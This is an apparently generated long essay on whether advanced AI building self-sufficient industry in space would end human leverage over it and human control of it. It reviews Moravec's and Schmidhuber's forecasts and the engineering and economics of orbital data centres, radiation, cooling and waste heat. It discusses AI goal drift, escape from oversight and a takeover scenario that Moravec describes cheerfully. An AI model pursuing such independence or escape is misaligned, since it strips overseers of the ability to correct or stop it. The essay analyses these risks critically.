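# Space Expansion by Advanced AI and What It Would Do to Human Bargaining Power and Control

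## The argument and where it came from

Space expansion by advanced AI is a hypothetical development in which AI systems build machines, power supplies and factories beyond Earth that can keep growing. Copying software onto more computers does not count, and neither does sending a single probe that lands, takes photographs and stops transmitting. Roboticists and futurists have written about the prospect since at least the early 1990s, usually as a forecast of who or what will end up living in space. The forecast also raises the question of what people on Earth could still offer, refuse or forbid an AI that had its own industry millions of kilometres away.

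A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including engineering and strategy. A misaligned AI pursues goals that neither its makers nor other people intended. It need not be hostile or superintelligent. Leverage is the ability to improve one's terms by withholding something or threatening a loss. Control here means the ability of humans to observe, instruct, correct, stop and cut off an AI system.

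Leverage and control are different, though they are easily confused. Striking dockworkers have leverage over a port they do not control, while a technician who can switch off a server controls it and does not need to bargain with it. An AI industry in space could weaken both leverage and control, though for different reasons and perhaps at different times.

### Five claims in a row

The argument is a chain, in which each claim leans on the ones before it:

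1. Machines can work where people cannot live.
2. Most of the energy and matter in the solar system lies off Earth.
3. A capable enough AI could build an industry out there.
4. That industry could become independent, so that it no longer needed parts, fuel or repairs from Earth.
5. Independence would change what humans can bargain for and what they can control.

These claims are very different in kind, and any of them can be false while the others are true. The one about energy follows from geometry. Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with its own radius *R*, while the Sun's output spreads over a sphere whose radius *d* is the distance from the Sun to Earth. Earth's share is therefore π*R*² / 4π*d*², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than one part in two billion. Most of the solar system's matter is also beyond Earth (Jupiter alone has more than 300 times Earth's mass), although little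 of it is easy to reach.

Probes and satellites already work in space. It is a harder engineering question whether machines could also work there as orbital data centres, which are satellites that carry AI chips, run on sunlight and shed their heat by radiation.

Building an industry in space is still conjecture. As of October 2026, AI systems run in data centres that people build, power and repair, and none has operated a whole chain of mines, refineries and factories by itself, even on Earth. Everything people use in space except solar power comes from Earth, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Will Pave the Way to Mars*. Centauri Dreams' *A Vision to Bootstrap the Solar System Economy* (2017) describes an optimistic plan that would start with only eight tonnes of machinery on the Moon. Even in that plan, people would operate the first robots remotely, and those robots are not expected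 to copy themselves completely.

A space industry could remain dependent on Earth because of a single item. A lunar factory that made all its own girders and motors but imported its computer chips would still depend on whoever shipped them. The claim about bargaining and control is about strategy, and the outcome depends on what the AI wants and how its makers built it, so an industry could need nothing from Earth and still obey orders from Earth.

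An argument that depends on many claims is less likely to hold than it feels. Someone who gives each of the five claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% is only illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities. If one of the claims failed, that would be little reassurance, because an AI that ran its own mines and factories on Earth could stop needing people without leaving the planet. Space matters to the argument because it offers so much room for growth and is so far from anyone who might interfere.

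### Moravec's orphaned research division

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had worked out most of this argument by the mid-1990s. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) starts from the premise that evolution fitted humans to Earth and left them badly equipped for anywhere else. Machines had already gone farther and seen more, despite being about as flexible as insects. As they grew smarter, he wrote, "space will be theirs." He expected organisations of robots to spread outward until little undeveloped frontier remained. They would then compete by making better use of the matter they already held, until nearly all of it was doing computation.

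Moravec took the essay to a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge spoke at the same meeting, and predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Marc Millis of NASA's Lewis Research Center took notes on the discussion, in which people questioned Moravec's assumption that the machines would keep a competitive drive from their origins as products designed to win markets. They asked why machines that were practically immortal and far beyond human understanding would keep that drive, and suggested that the machines might become addicted to pleasures of their own making and turn out harmless to everyone else.

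It is still a good objection, because the claims concern what an AI *could* build, and expecting that it *would* requires a separate reason.

Millis also recorded a bargain that Moravec imagined. The machines would get Earth's raw materials, including human bodies, and in exchange people would live in an "improved" synthetic environment as minds running on the machines' hardware. The bargain lacks any reason for the machines to give people anything. If they already held the rest of the solar system, they could presumably take Earth without a bargain.

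A few months later, Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, described the politics of a world around 2050 in which fully automated companies do all the work and the whole human race lives on a pension. He also explained what would restrain the companies. Only humans vote, so humans set the taxes, which he expected to be a company's largest expense. Most of a company's income comes from choosy human customers. Engineers build a version of corporate law into each company's software, so that it has no desire to cheat. "Police" clauses in that law require the law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue, by withholding services or by force. This is a fairly complete list of the sources of human leverage and control, and Moravec expected both to work for a while.

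Moravec thought that voters would tax large and dangerous facilities on Earth heavily, while competition for customers would force companies into ever bigger research projects. Together these pressures would push companies into space, where the vacuum and plentiful sunlight suit machines. A company would send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, and the colony would use local material and energy to grow into a facility of almost any size. At first, the research division would only send product designs back to Earth and get market feedback in return.

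But parent firms fail, and some divisions are orphaned. Moravec called these divisions "Exes", a name he also gave to former humans who had turned themselves into machines and given up the right to live on Earth. An orphaned division has no human customers and pays no tax. Its built-in laws seldom apply, and they fade as it redesigns itself with no voters to direct the changes. Moravec did not think the Exes would become monsters, since he expected former companies to keep much of their corporate law and thought a reputation for decency would be very valuable among beings that live indefinitely and remember everything. But reputation gives Exes much less reason to treat people well than to treat one another well, because people would have little to trade and no way to punish an Ex that cheated them.

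The example became better known through *Wired*, where Platt (1995) interviewed Moravec for the article *Superhumanism*. Platt pressed him on whether robot companies would hunt for loopholes. Moravec granted that the system of inbuilt laws and police clauses was unstable and that everything would depend on how people set it up. He said there would be no problem in space as long as parent companies controlled the colonies and people controlled the companies. But if a company went out of business and left its research division in space unsupervised, the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife."

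He then went further than he had in 1993, predicting that the wildlife would turn local materials into machines, use all the available solar energy, and spread toward Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he expected the takeover to be swift and painless and the machines to re-create people in simulation out of historical interest. He put the probability of his overall projection at 50% or more and seemed quite cheerful about the prospect.

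The bankruptcy story is useful because it requires so little wrongdoing. The AI starts out law-abiding, its owner disappears, and its goals drift, without anyone building a misaligned AI or any machine plotting an escape.

Moravec's bankruptcy scenario has a gap, because insolvency alone does not free the machines. When a real company goes bankrupt, a receiver takes over the assets and sells them, and a working factory on an asteroid would be worth a lot to the creditors. The machines must also be able to operate without anyone's money or spare parts, and the new owners must be unable to enforce their instructions. Moravec assumed the self-sufficiency. In the interview, robots on the asteroid build everything they need, including copies of themselves, from local ore and sunlight, so they no longer need an owner by the time the bankruptcy removes one.

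He told Platt to expect a first generation of universal robots around 2010 that could repair cars and clean bathrooms, but they did not appear by then. He also expected robots to do every job at least as well as people by around 2040. The missed date does not refute the mechanism, but it is a reason not to rely on the dates in this literature.

### Schmidhuber's trillions of factories

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a computer scientist whose laboratories in Munich and Switzerland developed neural networks that later ran in billions of phones. At the WIRED2016 event, he predicted that there would be trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt in 2050. Futurism reported the talk under the inaccurate headline *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, but he said AI would need another few million years to do that. He added that humans would not play a big role in space and that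 he was fine with that.

One factory becomes a trillion after about 40 doublings, since 2⁴⁰ is roughly 1.1 trillion. If the first were already running in October 2026, the number of factories would have to double about every seven months to reach a trillion by the end of 2050. No such factory exists yet, and every year of delay shortens the doubling time that the forecast requires. Such a pace is not obviously physically impossible for very small factories, but no one has demonstrated anything like it with machines that mine their own ore.

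He returned to the theme in a keynote in Geneva at the *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), held by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The programme dates the keynote to 7 June 2017. In ITU's rough transcript, he says that AIs will realise that most resources lie outside Earth's thin biosphere, which gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light. That fraction agrees with the geometry above. He says an AI civilisation would then set its own goals and expand "in a way where humans cannot follow", starting in this century.

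This time he said AI would cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, roughly ten times faster than he had said the year before. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), a tidier write-up of the same talk, the AIs travel by radio at the speed of light. That is fast enough to cross a galaxy about 100,000 light years wide in that time, but something slower would first have to carry the receivers out. These details matter little for Earth, but they suggest that he used the numbers to convey scale and did not derive them from a model.

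Moravec and Schmidhuber give different reasons for AIs to go into space, and so place the loss of human control at different times. Moravec's machines go because companies send them, so they start out following human instructions and people lose control of them later. Schmidhuber's AIs set their own goals and go because they have noticed that the resources are there. People have therefore lost control of them before any launch, and distance only makes the loss harder to reverse.

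### Peace through distance, or the end of leverage

What happens to the people left on Earth? Writers who accept much the same premises have reached opposite answers.

The hopeful version of the argument treats space expansion as a way to avoid conflict between humans and AI. In *Why space colonization will be fully automated*, Campa, Szocik and Braddock (2019) argued that machines will settle space and crewed missions will only assist, because space mining is very profitable, humans cannot survive for long periods in space, and automation is already the leading trend on Earth. They also considered what they called a speculative hypothesis, that machine learning might lead to runaway superintelligence, and proposed that fully automated colonisation could prevent some of the unwanted effects, such as a contest for resources between humankind and a hostile AI. The essayist Zeljko Svedic likewise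 sees expansion as a way to avoid conflict over Earth.

The argument for using machines in space is stronger than the argument that expansion into space would bring peace. It is well established that human bodies do badly in space, which favours machines regardless of who owns them. The profitability of space mining is a forecast about an industry that does not yet exist. More room would reduce competition for resources only if the AI's demands stay small relative to the supply, or if taking Earth is not worth the effort.

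Others simply assume the peaceful outcome. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), which simulates how common intelligent life might be in the universe, takes it as reasonable that an AI would see a biological intelligence as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore or study it. But that assumption concerns a species unrelated to the AI and presumably distant from it. Humans would have made the AI and would live near it, might still be able to switch it off, and could build a rival.

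An older version of the hopeful picture had a time limit. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis imagined that the people who want to build superintelligent machines would leave Earth to the people who oppose them. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a message to an online discussion, compared this with Moravec's forecast and read Moravec as predicting only temporary stability, in which the AIs in space would leave Earth alone for some time. Whether an expanding AI would have reason to leave Earth alone for longer is a large, separate dispute.

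The darker answer does not depend on AI attacking Earth. Few of the constraints Moravec listed in 1993 would still hold for a division that has lost its parent company and no longer needs supplies. It pays no taxes and has no human customers, and the companies that might police it are far away. On this view, people might be perfectly safe, but expansion ends their leverage because they have nothing left to withhold, even if it also ends the conflict over resources.

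So the two conclusions are more compatible than they look. An AI that wants nothing from Earth has little reason to fight over it or to make concessions to anyone living there. If the AI still pursues what people intended, losing leverage may do them little harm. If it is misaligned, their safety depends on it staying indifferent to Earth, which they could not enforce.

Timing is also a problem, because people have the most bargaining power while the machines in space still need launches, parts and repairs from Earth. To use automated colonisation to avoid conflict, people would have to help the machines through that period, and would have less bargaining power at the end of it.

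## Running computers and robots where people cannot live

The space probe Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977 and was still sending data more than 45 years later, with no crew and no physical repairs. A space industry would also need a great deal of computing, and heavy work such as digging and refining, in places where nobody can come to replace a broken part. Companies put the first data-centre chips into orbit only in late 2025.

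### What harms people and what harms machines

A person in a vacuum passes out in about 15 seconds. To stay alive in space, each person needs a pressurised cabin at room temperature, plus several kilograms of water and food and roughly 0.8 kg of oxygen a day. In weightlessness, an astronaut who doesn't exercise hard can lose 1% or more of the mineral in the hip bones every month. A computer needs electricity, a way to get rid of heat, and some protection from radiation, but no oxygen, water or food, and its operators can switch it off for months.

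Radiation harms people and chips at very different doses. The best public figures come from Project Suncatcher, Google's research project to run AI on satellites. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* that a chip in their preferred orbit, behind shielding equal to 10 mm of aluminium, would absorb about 150 rad a year (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A person absorbing protons at that rate would exceed NASA's career limit for astronauts, 600 millisieverts, within about five months.

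Google's team exposed one of its own AI chips, a Trillium tensor processing unit (TPU), to a proton beam. As radiation dose accumulates, it damages a chip by trapping charge in its insulating layers. A few hundred rad in a short time can kill a person, but the chip's memory first malfunctioned after 2,000 rad, which would take more than 13 years to accumulate in that orbit. Everything else on the chip kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose the team tried on a single chip.

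Bit flips are harder to deal with. A single particle can change a 0 to a 1 inside a working chip, and the chip may keep computing with the wrong number without reporting an error. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured about one such silent error per 17 rad, or about nine per chip per year. If a chip answers one query a second, roughly one answer in three million would be wrong, a rate they thought was probably acceptable.

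Errors do more harm in training, because one wrong number can affect everything the chips calculate afterwards. At the same error rate, a training run on 10,000 chips would have a silent error about every six minutes. The Google team left the effect on training for further study. Engineers can repeat important calculations, save progress often and use processors with built-in protection. But radiation-hardened processors often lag behind commercial ones in performance and efficiency, according to *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from two Beijing universities.

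These results also apply to only one orbit. Farther out, a chip avoids the protons that Earth's magnetic field traps, but it is fully exposed to solar storms.

The Moon is harder on machines than its advocates suggest. In a short forum post, *AI and Planet Earth are incompatible*, archeon (2023) called the Moon a perfect match for AI because it has no water, no weather and very low gravity. A commenter replied that its temperature swings are bad for silicon. The ground near the equator reaches about 120 °C at noon and falls to about −170 °C before dawn.

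Power is a bigger problem, because the lunar night lasts about two weeks. A machine that draws one kilowatt needs 354 kilowatt-hours of storage to run through those 354 hours. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, an engineering study by a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, puts spacecraft batteries at 150–265 watt-hours per kilogram. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the battery would weigh almost 1.8 tonnes. He estimates that an entire orbital data centre in nearly constant sunlight would weigh only 34–59 kg per kilowatt, before accounting for outdated chips or breakdowns.

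A lunar industry would therefore need a nuclear reactor, or a site on one of the ridges near the poles that are sunlit most of the time, to avoid shutting down for half of every month. China's Yutu-2 rover hibernated through the lunar nights with a radioactive source to keep it warm. India's Pragyan rover, which landed in 2023, had no such source and did not restart after its first night.

Lunar dust is another problem. It is sharp, because no wind or water has rounded it, and it clings to whatever it touches. It wore away at the Apollo astronauts' suits and got into the seals. On a robot, it can grind down joints and cover solar cells, and a dusty radiator absorbs more sunlight. Low gravity also makes digging harder, because a digger on the Moon weighs a sixth of what it does on Earth and needs anchors or ballast to push into the ground.

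A computer in orbit avoids the dust and the two-week night, which is one reason why companies have started there.

### Why cold space does not make cooling easy

In space, heat can leave a machine only as radiation, mostly infrared light. Winter air cools a hot object by touching it and carrying heat away, but a vacuum contains almost nothing that can do this, which is why thermos flasks have a vacuum in their walls. The public pitch for orbital data centres, which Via Satellite (2026) summed up as "AI needs power, space has sunlight, vacuum is cold", is therefore misleading about the cold.

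The amount follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law. For each side of a panel that faces open space,

P = εσAT⁴

where *P* is the heat shed in watts, *A* is the area in square metres and *T* is the panel's temperature in kelvin. The emissivity ε runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the surface radiates, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸.

The rate at which a warm surface radiates heat limits cooling in space, and a colder sky does not increase that rate. The low temperature of deep space, about 2.7 K, therefore hardly matters. A panel at room temperature would lose only about 1% less heat, on net, if the sky around it were at 100 K.

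A data centre that uses 1 gigawatt, the size of the large campuses now on the ground, turns nearly all of that electricity into heat, which it would have to radiate away in space. At 300 K (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each side of a radiator panel emits about 413 watts per square metre, so a two-sided panel emits about 830. Radiating a gigawatt takes about 1.2 square kilometres of panel. Sunlight near Earth delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, so solar cells at 30% efficiency would need another 2.5 square kilometres to power the data centre.

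Because temperature enters to the fourth power, a hotter radiator can be much smaller:

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed by a two-sided panel | Panel needed for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 W/m² | 1.2 km² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,530 W/m² | 0.65 km² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 2,610 W/m² | 0.38 km² |

Heat flows only from hot to cold, so the chips must be hotter than the radiator. The temperature drops at each step between them, through the chip's packaging, the cold plate and the coolant. Turyshev points out that a radiator at 77 °C already leaves little room for these drops, since fast processors need to stay well below the temperature that would destroy them. Pumping the coolant harder reduces the temperature difference between chip and radiator, but the pumps use power, which becomes more heat.

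Real radiators also shed less net heat than the formula gives because they absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth below. Turyshev subtracts this absorbed heat from what each square metre can shed. A panel that absorbs 20% as much heat as it gives off must be 25% larger to compensate, and one that absorbs 40% as much must be 67% larger. Designers therefore turn radiators edge-on to the Sun.

With these losses included, his worked example of a 1-megawatt data centre needs 2,500 square metres of radiating surface and 5,640 square metres of solar cells. He allows for ageing cells, electrical losses and the power that the rest of the spacecraft uses. Scaled up to a gigawatt, the solar cells alone would cover 5.6 square kilometres, more than twice the simple estimate.

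Cooling in orbit is possible, and it depends mostly on the area and mass of the panels that release the heat. In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with help from the AI model Claude, Ugo Bardi correctly notes that there is potentially no upper limit on how much heat a machine can release into deep space, but that the rate is still a problem. An operator can always add another panel, but someone has to build it and get it to orbit.

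### What has flown

Computers were already running in orbit before November 2025. Li and colleagues describe a European satellite that used AI to discard cloudy pictures, and commercial high-performance computers aboard the International Space Station. That November, Starcloud, a start-up in Washington State, launched a 60 kg satellite with a different type of chip, the Nvidia H100. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that fills data centres on Earth. Within weeks the company said it had trained a small language model on the works of Shakespeare and run Google's Gemini, according to Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026).

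Starcloud's first satellite achieved a real first, but on a tiny scale. Its next satellite should weigh 450 kg and generate about 8 kilowatts, roughly 100 times as much power as the first, according to *Nvidia вложилась в Starcloud* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. The first would therefore generate around 80 watts. An H100 can draw several hundred watts at full load, so the one on board presumably cannot run at that level for long.

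Google launched its own test satellite on 1 October 2026. It is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs, together about as powerful as one server. Its chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to shut down and cool off, the project's director told the New York Times, as Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* relates. Its solar arrays supply about one kilowatt, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*

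Li and colleagues report similar evidence from two Chinese test satellites, BUPT-1 and BUPT-2. Readings from BUPT-1 showed that heat and available energy limited its computing more than the chip's rated speed did. When the researchers ran a model that handles both pictures and text, overheating interrupted the work, and the software had to save its progress and resume. On BUPT-2, a new method of sending software updates cut transmission time by 57% on average, and every update arrived correctly.

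These flights show that ordinary AI chips can survive in orbit, at least for a while. Nobody has yet shown that a large cluster of them can run there continuously.

Large clusters need fast links as well as power, because AI chips in a training run constantly exchange results. Existing laser links between satellites carry up to about 100 gigabits a second, while Google wants around 10,000. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the received power falls with the square of the distance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore propose flying the satellites very close together. Their example has 81 satellites inside a circle of 1 km radius, with some neighbours 100–200 metres apart.

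Each satellite would follow a slightly different orbit with the same period, so the group would change shape twice on every trip around Earth without drifting apart. Simulations suggest that holding formation would take little fuel. In a laboratory test, the team sent 800 gigabits a second each way over a link through a short stretch of air. Google plans to launch two satellites in 2027 to test the links in orbit.

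### A million satellites on paper

The rocket company SpaceX, which now also owns Elon Musk's AI firm xAI, has by far the largest plan. On 30 January 2026 it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, to put up to one million data-centre satellites in orbit. The application refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. An FCC notice on the application describes a Type II civilisation as one that can use the entire energy output of its star. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026.

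SpaceX calls the system Starmind. Each satellite would span 70 to 75 metres, with solar panels that supply up to 250 kilowatts and 110 square metres of double-sided liquid radiators, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Each satellite's computers would use 175 kilowatts on average, or 175 gigawatts across a million satellites, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*. All the data centres on Earth used about 55 gigawatts on average in 2025.

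If 110 square metres is the area of one face, the radiator law gives a rough operating temperature of 80 °C for shedding 175 kilowatts and 113 °C for shedding 250 kilowatts. These temperatures are physically possible, but the chips would have to run hotter still. SpaceX seems to have accepted a hotter radiator to keep it small.

Nvidia announced the computer for these satellites on 1 December 2026. *The heart of Starmind*, on Space.com, reports that it fits 72 GPUs into a third of the space of the ground version and has features for tolerating radiation and recovering from bit flips. Musk has promised a first launch in the last quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has applied to the FCC for its own project.

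The FCC's approval is weaker than the headlines suggested. It mainly covers backup radio links, according to TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'*, and the FCC considered commercial viability outside its job. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, or it can lose the licence. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris-avoidance plan for satellites below 600 km only, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

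SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed in March to answer critics, gave a sample layout of 998,240 satellites, all of which would fly above 680 km. Unless the layout has changed, that last condition means SpaceX still needs a further approval for essentially the whole system.

### Whether it could pay

Google and Turyshev both ask when orbital computing could compete with data centres on the ground, but they put different things on the scale.

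Google's team compared the cost of launching a solar-powered satellite with a data centre's electricity bill. If launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like the current Starlink internet satellites would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year, spread over a five-year life. American data centres pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year for electricity. Orbit looks competitive on that comparison, but the team left out the cost of building the satellite and said they were not offering a full economic analysis.

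They also assumed a light satellite, at about 20 kg per kilowatt of solar power. With Turyshev's 34–59 kg for each kilowatt that reaches the chips, the same calculation gives about $1,400 to $2,400 a year. This is still within the range of American power bills, but no longer near the bottom.

Turyshev set a harder test, in which building and launching the satellite must together cost no more than the equivalent infrastructure on the ground. At 40 kg per kilowatt, that leaves $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for both. A dedicated Falcon 9 launch alone currently costs 3.4 to 13.5 times that much. Even if launch fell to $200 per kilogram, only $50 to $800 per kilogram would remain for a working spacecraft, and even $800 would be a very low price for one.

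Google's team estimated that launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by around 2035 if Starship, SpaceX's much larger new rocket, flies about 180 times a year. The estimate assumes that SpaceX's prices will keep falling by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched, as they have in the past. When the Falcon Heavy rocket appeared, the price was about $1,800 per kilogram and SpaceX had launched 400 tonnes in total. A ninefold drop from that price would take about ten doublings, or roughly 370,000 more tonnes.

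The extrapolation is reasonable but fragile, as they admit. SpaceX has launched far more than 400 tonnes since Falcon Heavy's debut, yet the list price of a Falcon 9 has gone up. Past price drops came with new rockets, so the extrapolation depends almost entirely on Starship.

Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, expects orbital data centres to match the cost of those on the ground by mid-2028, about seven years before Google's date for cheap launch. His forecast is based on Starcloud-3, a planned satellite that weighs three tonnes and supplies 200 kilowatts, or 15 kg per kilowatt. That is less than half of Turyshev's lowest figure. Starcloud's next satellite, scheduled for launch in January 2027, comes to about 56 kg per kilowatt.

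*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving mass by putting solar cells, chips and radiators into the same panels, with short copper links instead of lasers. Google's team expects something similar in the long run. But nobody has flown such a design, so it is weak evidence for a date only two years away.

Investors seem willing to take the risk. Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $2.3 billion, according to CNA's *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at $2.3 billion in latest funding*. But SpaceX warned its own investors that orbital computing is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Via Satellite. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), a study with funding from the European Space Agency, cites recent research finding that orbital data centres still cost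 more than those on Earth.

Smaller uses of orbital computing look more promising. Satellites already take more pictures than their radios can send down, so it makes sense to process the pictures on board and transmit only the results. Rick Ward, whose company OrbitsEdge makes small computers for satellites, says the industry has to begin with such tasks because orbital computing still costs far more than computing on the ground (Saxena, 2026, *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*).

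Turyshev's calculations support that view. Orbital computers serving people on Earth must also exchange data with the ground over limited links that clouds and crowded ground stations interrupt. Work that begins and ends in space avoids that bottleneck.

The economic case against orbital computing assumes that customers on Earth could buy the same service for less from data centers on the ground. It does not apply to an AI that wanted computing power in space for its own purposes. Such an AI could do this without competing on price, as long as it could buy or build the satellites.

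### Repair and debris

When a TPU fails on Earth, a technician replaces it, which Google's team calls simple and cheap but "obviously impracticable in space". Their main solution is to include spare chips from the start, which adds mass and cost. Software is easier to fix remotely, as the updates to BUPT-2 showed, but an update can't fix a loose connector.

A tiny meteoroid or a fleck of old paint can puncture a radiator's coolant pipe, and the expected number of punctures grows in proportion to the radiator's area and its years in orbit. A large radiator therefore needs many sections that can be shut off separately, and the extra valves and pipes make it heavier.

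Ward replies that hardware with few moving parts can run for decades. It might, but AI chips become outdated much sooner. A satellite with chips from 2028 that still works in 2045 would be little use to a company competing with new data centres, though it might suit an owner with no better computers.

Other satellite operators worry most about collisions. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's application. The astrophysicist Adam Becker warned of a chain reaction in which fragments from one collision cause the next.

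SpaceX answered that its satellites would take up only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. That figure is not very reassuring, because each satellite moves through that space at more than 7 km a second, and the company plans to pack its satellites into a few thin layers. Its safety record is a better argument, since in March 2026 it claimed more than 20,000 satellite-years of experience with only one dead satellite left in orbit. It has also promised to test each new satellite at a lower altitude before raising it.

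But the record comes from Starlink, whose satellites mostly fly at around 550 km. At that height, the thin upper air drags a dead satellite down within a few years. At 1,000 km, it can stay up for many decades or centuries. If 1% of a million satellites died at 1,000 km, they would leave 10,000 uncontrolled objects, nearly as many as all the Starlink satellites now in space.

### Every part still comes from Earth

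Factories on Earth build all of these satellites, from the chips to the radiators, and rockets carry them into orbit. Starcloud is setting up its production line in Woodinville, Washington. Whether anyone could make such chips in space is a much harder question than whether the chips can run there.

The dependence continues after a satellite reaches orbit. Google's team assumes that a Starlink satellite lasts five years. If Starmind's satellites last as long, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 every year to keep a million working. Starcloud expects Starship to carry 50 of its three-tonne satellites at a time. At 50 per flight, replacements alone would take about 4,000 launches a year, or 11 a day.

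SpaceX set its annual record of 165 orbital flights in 2025, with a rocket smaller than Starship. Musk is aiming for 30 Starship launches a day by 2030, so the replacements would fit within his target. But launches can stop with little warning. Saxena reports that a Vulcan rocket failed in November 2026 and destroyed 40 of Amazon's satellites, when Falcon 9 flights from Florida had also been on hold. If launches stopped for good, a fleet of satellites that last five years would lose about a fifth of its computers each year and have almost none left within about five years.

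## Why growth would push industry off Earth

Moving an industry into space mostly adds costs while factories on Earth still make every part. But independent researcher Carl Shulman argues that a machine economy could still outgrow Earth. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he imagines AI and robots doing all the work, so that a shortage of workers no longer slows growth. Factories then build more factories until they run out of something robots cannot make more of. He suggests this could be metals, room for solar panels, or the planet's capacity to shed heat.

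The podcast's introduction calls heat the limit that is "toughest to engineer your way out of". Shulman himself does not rank the three limits, though he says heat would stop an economy that ran on nuclear reactors.

### The waste heat limit

Almost all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, whether it first powers a car, a furnace or a chip. Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. The waste heat limit is the level of energy use on Earth above which this heat would warm the planet dangerously. This warming is separate from the warming caused by carbon dioxide, so a fusion plant that emitted no carbon would still add as much heat per joule as a coal fire.

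Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) of power. Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so adding one watt to every square metre takes about 510 TW, and today's waste heat comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), an analysis of how growing civilisations could overheat their planets, gives the same figure. The carbon dioxide that people have added to the air traps around fifty times as much heat, so waste heat is a minor problem at present.

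Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre, and the best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is that this eventually warms the planet by 3 °C. Each extra watt per square metre therefore causes about 0.75 °C of eventual warming, a ratio called the climate sensitivity. At that rate, 1 °C of warming takes about 1.33 watts per square metre, or 680 TW over the Earth's whole surface, on top of the 20 TW people use today. The total of 700 TW is 35 times current use, or just over five doublings.

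| Doublings of energy use | Total use | Extra heat per square metre | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160 TW | 0.3 W | 0.2 °C |
| 5 | 640 TW | 1.2 W | 0.9 °C |
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 2.5 W | 1.9 °C |
| 7 | 2,560 TW | 5.0 W | 3.7 °C |
| 8 | 5,120 TW | 10 W | 7.5 °C |

The exact sensitivity matters less than one might expect. The simple formula in *Waste Heat and Habitability* leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, and gives only about 0.3 °C per watt. Even at that sensitivity, 1 °C of warming arrives after 6.4 doublings.

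The speed of growth matters much more. In projections described by UC San Diego, the physicist Tom Murphy assumes that energy use keeps growing tenfold each century, as it has in the past. At that pace, a 35-fold increase takes about 150 years. But in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If energy use doubled along with output, the same increase would take about five years. The oceans take decades to warm, so most of the warming would arrive after the economy had passed the limit.

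More efficient chips could postpone the problem. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, note that a modern AI chip draws more than 1,000 watts while a human brain runs on 20. If future chips could do the same work on 20 watts, computing could grow fiftyfold, or between five and six doublings, without releasing any more heat. Growth beyond that would release more heat again.

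*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses a much higher ceiling, the "Kelvin Limit", at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100 °C. By the radiation law, an Earth with no greenhouse effect would reach this limit after about 14 doublings, and the real Earth would reach it sooner. As many as nine doublings could therefore separate the first degree of warming from the Kelvin Limit.

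That gap weakens the argument that heat will drive machines into space. People, crops and forests need the lower limit, but many machines could tolerate a much hotter planet. An AI that did not care about life on Earth could keep building there for several more doublings. Heat would push industry off Earth early only if someone wanted to keep Earth habitable and could enforce the lower limit.

### How far sunlight stretches the limit

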